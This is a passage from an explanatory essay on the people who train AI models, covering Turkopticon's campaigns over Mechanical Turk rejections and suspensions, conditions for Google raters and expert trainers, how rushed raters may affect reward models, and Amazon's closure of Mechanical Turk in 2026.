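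Krista Pawloski, a Turker in Michigan and an organizer with Turkopticon, was one of the people the survey team interviewed. She said that the best tasks disappeared so quickly that Turkers left their computers on overnight and sometimes started work at 3 a.m. Some tasks were emotionally taxing, and so was the constant fear of missing work or being suspended without a reason. "We deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood," she said. Her complaints were more about Amazon and its requesters than about judging AI answers, and Turkers had been making similar ones since 2008.

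People with a more conventional employer could also lose their work suddenly. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. This happened during a dispute over pay and conditions, but the timing alone does not prove retaliation. According to Outlook Business, some of the raters also alleged that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system that could replace them. The company had declined to comment on working conditions when The Nation (2025) reported on them that May.

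Platforms may know a great deal about their workers, who often know very little about their clients. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data-protection law against Scale AI, which runs Outlier, a platform for AI trainers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported the accusation that Scale AI was spying on its trainers. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), the complaints concern tracking by third parties, biometric identity checks and unanswered requests from workers to see their own data. Regulators have yet to rule on these allegations.

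### Whether poor conditions make worse models

Labor advocates often add the practical argument that hurried and badly instructed workers produce worse AI. If this is true, companies have a selfish reason to treat workers better.

Random mistakes by workers do less harm to a reward model than mistakes most workers make in the same direction. Suppose careful workers would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but a fifth of all choices are random clicks. A would then win 74% of the comparisons, and the reward model would still score A higher, by about 1.0 points instead of 1.4. But if workers don't have time to check facts, a confident wrong answer may regularly beat a modest correct one, and the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

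Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though their more detailed instructions warned that the assistant made up websites. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. They also noticed that paying Upwork workers by the hour made it easier to encourage very good conversations, while Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, had an incentive to finish quickly. This is some of the best evidence for the advocates' argument, because it comes from a developer with no stake in it. But it rests on the researchers' impressions and spot-checks, and they did not compare the accuracy of hourly and per-task workers.

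Rates of agreement are inconclusive evidence of how well the workers judged responses. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's workers agreed with one another 73% of the time. OpenAI's screening test doesn't necessarily explain that rate, since a second group of its workers, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time. Workers may also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and at Anthropic the workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

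The evidence on time limits is mostly testimony. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote a rater who had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video could last three hours, and who believed that any extra minutes went unpaid. More than half of the respondents with target times said these were often too short to do a task accurately. Many skipped such tasks or passed them on, which presumably spared the models some bad judgments. According to the report, raters had been able to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. That could well have let errors through, but the report includes no measurements of Google's models before and after the change.

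The argument that hurrying workers harms the models is plausible, especially for checking facts, but it remains unproven without a comparison of models trained on the judgments of hurried and unhurried workers. Anthropic's results suggest that the damage can be modest, since its assistant improved markedly without elaborate quality controls. Workers preferred its answers to those of professional writers 57% of the time, though workers who don't check links may be unreliable judges of answer quality.

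### What AI feedback and specialists have replaced

Much of the labor critique describes work that AI companies now need less. A language model can compare two answers faster and more cheaply than a person can. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI within months of hiring Turkers to provoke its assistant. In this method, a model used a list of written principles to judge which answers were less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that, for summaries and dialogue, training on a model's preferences gave results comparable to training on human ones.

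A Swiss study in 2023 estimated that as many as 46% of Turkers were themselves using AI models to complete their tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that this can make workers' answers more alike. Requesters who paid for independent human judgment might instead have received chatbot output that they could have generated themselves for less.

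Companies still hired people, but they began to hire professionals. Software can test whether a program runs, so a model can learn coding by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes how AI companies pay these workers to create one. A worker writes a request, an ideal answer and a detailed checklist of what makes the answer good, which can take several hours. A model can then use the checklist to grade any number of new answers.

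This work can pay very well. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for civil rights attorneys. These are advertised rates for scarce skills, so they are weak evidence of typical earnings. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

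Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. A 2025 estimate put the number of Google's outside AI workers at up to 12,000. The figures for these two companies alone show that AI feedback has not made human labor unnecessary. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the kinds of people who do the better-paid work: laid-off office staff, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them could choose other work in a better job market, but not all of them could in 2026.

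Higher pay did not bring security. 凤凰网 describes a content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her job to ChatGPT. A recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's site, but it looked suspicious, so she closed the page. Weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply, was interviewed by an AI, and joined a project. She had to install monitoring software, and managers called the company whose model she was training only "the client". She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. After two days the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. Katya had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

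## Campaigns, alliances and demands on AI developers, 2020 to 2026

Turkopticon campaigned mainly against Amazon's rules, and only later and less directly against the companies that build AI. According to Irani's 2025 history of the group, it began by opposing mass rejections, which the overwhelming majority of Turkers who answered its 2020 survey wanted stopped.

Sherry Stanley, the lead organizer, had done about 80 simple tasks for one requester when she decided to wait for some approvals before doing more. The requester rejected all the tasks, and neither the requester nor Amazon answered her messages. In Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a collection of complaints that Turkers compiled with academic allies, another worker describes having 57 tasks rejected by a single requester and needing about 5,000 more approvals to get back to a 99% rating.

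### The petition

At the end of 2021, Turkopticon launched a petition to the managers of Mechanical Turk. It asked Amazon to limit how many rejections counted toward a worker's approval rating, for example to ten a day, when a requester rejected everything. It also asked Amazon to work out improvements with the Turkers' forums.

The organizers had consulted friendly requesters as well as Turkers, and the cap they proposed was modest. Requesters could still reject bad work without paying for it. "Workers believe in rejections because unfortunately, there are bad workers," Turkopticon explained in the petition.

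Even so, the cap would have made a large difference. Take a Turker with 990 approvals from 1,000 tasks who receives 57 rejections in one day. If only ten count, her rating falls to 98%, and she needs *x* further approvals to get back to 99%:

(990 + *x*) / (1,010 + *x*) = 0.99

This gives *x* = 990, compared with 5,643 under Amazon's rules. At a minute per task, she would need about 16 hours of flawless work instead of 94.

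A requester could have got around the cap by spreading the rejections over six days, though one who only wanted free work would have had no reason to do so. The cap would also have protected beginners less, because the approval rate of a Turker with 50 approvals and no rejections would still have dropped to 83% after ten rejections.

The petition had over 500 signatures within a month and over 2,200 by March 2022, according to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 17* (2022). Requesters, tech workers and other supporters signed it too, so the total doesn't show how many Turkers wanted the cap.

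It did help the organizers get a hearing, and by June 2022 they had met Amazon's Mechanical Turk team twice. Turkopticon's *Newsletter 19* (2022) reports that Amazon had replaced an "old script" with a "recording mechanism" that involved its leadership in rejections, and that the team wanted the organizers' help with communications on the website. It is unclear what the new mechanism did, and it did not prevent the largest mass rejection that Turkopticon documented, which happened two months later.

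### AI Insights and 70,000 rejected tasks

On 19 August 2022 a requester called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks at a penny each. Turkers could by then see requesters' approval ratings, and AI Insights' was 99%. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* says this made workers feel safe, and some did hundreds of the tasks. AI Insights rejected all of the work almost immediately. Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue* attributes the rejections to an error in the requester's code, and reports that AI Insights' rating fell to 5% only afterward, too late to warn these workers.

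The whole batch was worth only about $700. A Turker who had done 200 of the tasks lost $2 in pay. But if her rating had been exactly 99%, she needed 19,800 more approvals to restore it, compared with 990 under the proposed cap.

Requesters had 30 days to reverse a rejection, and AI Insights let the deadline pass. According to Turkopticon, several Amazon representatives later agreed that the rejections had been unfair, and one asked whether the organizers knew what name AI Insights was now using. But Amazon refused to compensate the workers and said it could not make retroactive changes. At one meeting, the organizers brought in a Turker whose rating had fallen so far after a mass rejection that she could no longer work. Krista Pawloski, who was there, recalled that Amazon still said it couldn't remove rejections from workers' records.

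That may not have been strictly true. Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers* describes forum posts by several Turkers who said their AI Insights rejections had been overturned after the deadline. The posts are weak evidence, but if they were accurate, somebody was able to change the records.

Amazon calls Mechanical Turk a "venue" in its *Participation Agreement* and says it is not involved in the tasks unless it is the requester. This is a reasonable argument against making Amazon judge whether a particular photograph has the right label, but a poor one against the cap, because Amazon itself calculated the approval ratings and let requesters use them to exclude workers. Amazon never adopted the cap. After delivering the petition, Turkopticon said on its website that it was still fighting for a change.

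### Account suspensions

Amazon could also suspend Turkers, which stopped them from taking tasks and sometimes from withdrawing money they had already earned. Turkopticon had much more success contesting suspensions, because it could ask Amazon to correct a mistake without asking it to change a rule. By March 2021 the organizers had won their first reinstatement, for a worker in India.

In one case Amazon suspended a mother after her son began doing tasks from the same house. Amazon's software had flagged their shared internet address as a sign that one person was using two accounts to get paid twice for the same study. She appealed and heard nothing until Turkopticon took up the case. Amazon then admitted the mistake and restored her account. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) reports that Amazon gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

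Amazon had a legitimate reason to look for duplicate accounts, since a study is worth little if the same person answers it several times. Companies also argue that explaining how they detect fraud would help people evade it. Irani replies that a secure system should withstand an opponent who knows how it works. That principle suits encryption better than fraud detection, because a cheat who learns that Amazon checks internet addresses can use another one. But Amazon would have revealed little by telling the mother that her account shared an address with someone else's and letting her explain.

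404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* reported that about 30 locked-out Turkers contacted Turkopticon in early 2024, and that it raised money to support them. One was Pawloski, who by her own count had completed almost a million tasks with about 140 rejections. Krystal Kauffman, Stanley's successor as lead organizer, said that Turkopticon had discussed the cause with Amazon for two weeks. When the affected workers met and compared their experiences, they traced the lockouts to a particular task in half an hour.

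A larger wave of suspensions began that May and peaked in late August. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that Amazon told suspended workers there was a problem with their payment accounts, although they could still use those accounts to shop at Amazon. Customer service advised some to open new Mechanical Turk accounts, and two who did were then banned. A 68-year-old man told Turkopticon that he couldn't buy food or pay his rent.

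Turkopticon posted a form for affected workers on 25 August and had 305 reports by the end of the first week of September. When the article appeared, Turkopticon had confirmed only 146 reinstatements. Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers, that it had fixed every account and that Turkopticon's figures were wrong. It also disputed the dates but would not elaborate. Pawloski pointed out that some workers might have given up and not noticed that their accounts were working again, so both sides may have been partly right about the reinstatements.

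By October 2026, Pawloski estimated that the group had helped to fix the erroneous suspensions of over 1,000 Turkers. There is no independent count, and Amazon would presumably have restored some of these accounts anyway. The shared-address case is better evidence that the organizers made a difference, because Amazon had ignored the worker's own appeal.

The organizers' contact with Amazon became fairly routine. They sent its staff a weekly report on requesters with low approval ratings and asked about tax forms on behalf of confused workers. This helped both Turkers and Amazon. The organizers were now doing much of the repair work for Amazon that Irani had grown tired of doing herself.

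### What the allies supplied

Turkopticon depended on outsiders for money and technical skill. The Tech Workers Coalition, a network that includes programmers, janitors and rideshare drivers, supplied volunteers to help run the servers and maintain the code. It also gave Stanley space in its newsletter to ask better-paid tech workers for monthly donations. Part of the money was to pay Turkers for organizing, because they couldn't do tasks while talking to other Turkers.

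Jacob Van Dehy, one of the coalition's engineers, gave programmers a selfish reason to help. In Turkopticon's *Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Launch Effort To Push Back* (2021), he compared a software developer to a machinist in 1978, whose well-paid job was ripe for automation.

Coworker.org, a nonprofit that helps workers without a union, hosted the petition. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) supported the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research and publish accounts of their own conditions. Kauffman helped coordinate the inquiry. Contributors wrote about Syrian refugees in Lebanon who label data, Kenyans who lost work when a platform closed, and Turkers whom Amazon paid in gift cards. The inquiry brought Turkopticon and the African Content Moderators Union together as fellow researchers, but the two groups had different employers and, as far as the published record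 shows, made no joint demand of any company.

The same is true of Turkopticon's work with American unions. Pawloski and another organizer, Brook, contributed to the 2025 survey report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a clear case of joint work. In its review of 2025, Turkopticon also lists the Athena Coalition as a close ally but doesn't describe a specific project with it. Other items on the list, such as podcasts, newspaper interviews and a talk to Michigan school boards, brought workers' accounts to people who would not otherwise have heard them, but this publicity does not show that the groups could act together.

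By 2024 much AI training work had moved to other platforms, and many Turkers had followed it. In May Kauffman announced that Turkopticon would "assist ALL data workers". The decision made sense, but it didn't give the group authority to speak for people on those platforms. Turkopticon had spent years learning Amazon's rules and getting to know its staff, and would have to start again with each new company.

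### What they asked for

Turkopticon directed most of its demands at Amazon, which owned the marketplace. Workers in some countries wanted to be paid in money instead of Amazon gift cards. One Turker with 210,000 approved tasks had to find relatives and friends who wanted something from Amazon, buy it for them with the earnings and collect the cash. Others could not correct their records. A Turker who moved from Virginia to California was still listed in Virginia 16 months later and so missed studies for Californians. Workers could also be suspended if their address didn't match their location.

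Demands on AI developers were less specific, partly because requesters could use pseudonyms and Turkers often didn't know who the developers were. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times and could only infer who the customer was. In *Living in the Hidden Realm of AI*, Stanley (2021) therefore asked for disclosure as well as fair pay and credit, writing that Turkers deserved to know what they were building and for whom.

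Amazon was also an AI developer, and a Turkopticon blog post accused it of using cheap labor from Turkers to build its Titan models without recognizing the workers. The writer also guessed that this had saved Amazon billions, introducing the claim with "I imagine".

| Demand | Made by | Addressed to | Reason | Result by the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on rejections that count | Turkopticon | Amazon | One faulty batch could ruin a rating | Not adopted |
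| A say in the rules | Turkopticon | Amazon | Turkers knew which rules did harm | Meetings, but no formal role |
| Reasons and appeals for suspensions | Turkopticon | Amazon | Workers lost income without knowing why | Individual accounts restored |
| Payment in money | Turkers, through Turkopticon | Amazon | Gift cards don't pay rent | Still unmet in 2023 |
| Correction of personal data | Turkopticon and Irani | Amazon and lawmakers | Old data blocked work and raised suspicion | No known general remedy |
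| Compensation for mistaken suspensions | Irani, as an ally | Platforms and lawmakers | Workers bore the cost of the platform's errors | $10 in the shared-address case |
| Fair pay, credit and disclosure | Turkopticon | AI developers and other requesters | Turkers' work trained their models | Left to each requester |
| Legal protection for data workers | Kauffman | US lawmakers | Contractors lack employees' rights | No comprehensive federal law |

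Irani's proposal on compensation is the most precise. The platform would estimate lost wages from the worker's past earnings, then add something for the distress and the time spent recovering the account. A Turker who usually made $150 a week and lost two weeks would receive at least $300. Amazon would have paid little if mistakes were as rare as it said, and having to pay for each one would have given it a reason to make fewer.

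### Why Turkers could not simply bargain

American antitrust law was a serious obstacle to demands about pay. It forbids competing businesses from agreeing on prices, and it generally treats independent contractors as businesses. Employees can bargain jointly for a higher wage, but if a thousand Turkers had agreed to refuse any task below 20 cents, a requester could have accused them of price fixing. A petition about how Amazon calculates ratings was presumably safer, since it did not set a price.

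Turkers could have tried to prove in court that they were employees, or that Amazon and the requesters jointly employed them. But each Turker worked for many requesters, so the case would have been harder than an Uber driver's and could have taken years or decades. Turkopticon described itself as an advocacy group, not a union.

Legislators had done little to remove these obstacles by the time Mechanical Turk closed. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, credits Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal with drawing attention to data workers, but writes that the United States still had no comprehensive federal framework to protect them. She thinks Congress pays too much attention to the jobs that AI may replace and too little to the people who train it. State law could also fall short. Irani notes that a California law requires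 online marketplaces to give written reasons for suspensions but lets them withhold information that would hinder fraud investigations, which is the information a wrongly suspended Turker would need.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers employment status and the use of software to manage workers, and it applies to sites for small online tasks. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Mechanical Turk had closed by then, so European Turkers could not use the directive against it.

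### The closing of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and assured existing users that the change would not affect them. Less than four weeks later it announced that it would close the marketplace on 30 September, which gave Turkers about five weeks to find other work. Amazon posted a banner by 25 August and sent an email on 27 August. Kauffman says that only a fraction of workers saw the banner, and that most of those she met heard the news from one another.

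The only reason Amazon gave in its notice was that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Pawloski said Mechanical Turk had been declining for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers left for competitors such as Prolific and Mercor. That explanation is plausible, and nothing suggests that Turkopticon's campaigns contributed much to the decision.

Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) promised to pay for all approved work. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject pending work, after which Amazon would automatically approve whatever remained. A rejection could now cost a Turker only the payment, because approval ratings no longer mattered. Workers had an extra month, until 30 November, to update their payment details. Amazon offered no compensation for the loss of future work. Workers could see their transaction histories until 28 January 2027, but the FAQ did not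 mention a way to take their ratings to another platform, which Gray and Suri had proposed allowing seven years earlier.

Kauffman had joined Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. She argued that Amazon had built a business on people with few other options and then abandoned them. She asked who is responsible for the people whose labor makes technological progress possible.

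Pawloski called the end of MTurk "bittersweet, but not unexpected". She had come to rely on the work after losing her job in 2012, because it let her care for a son with special needs. Her October essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, ran under the claim that human labor had fueled the rise of AI and could "also be used to halt it".

Data workers could probably disrupt some projects, especially if they had rare skills and refused to work at the same time. Halting AI would be far harder because workers cannot withdraw labels they have already supplied, and models can now do many of the comparisons that companies once paid people to make. The remaining workers are also scattered across competing platforms, and many need the money. Four years of campaigning had not persuaded Amazon to change one formula. When Mechanical Turk closed, all its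 workers stopped at once, but AI companies had already found other suppliers.

Turkopticon continued after Mechanical Turk closed. Dozens of Turkers contacted Pawloski when they heard about the closure, and she later wrote that the group had extended its support to workers on other platforms. Turkopticon still had more than half a million reviews of requesters, but workers could no longer use them to choose tasks on Mechanical Turk. The reviews would also be little help to someone like Katya, whose managers would not name the client.
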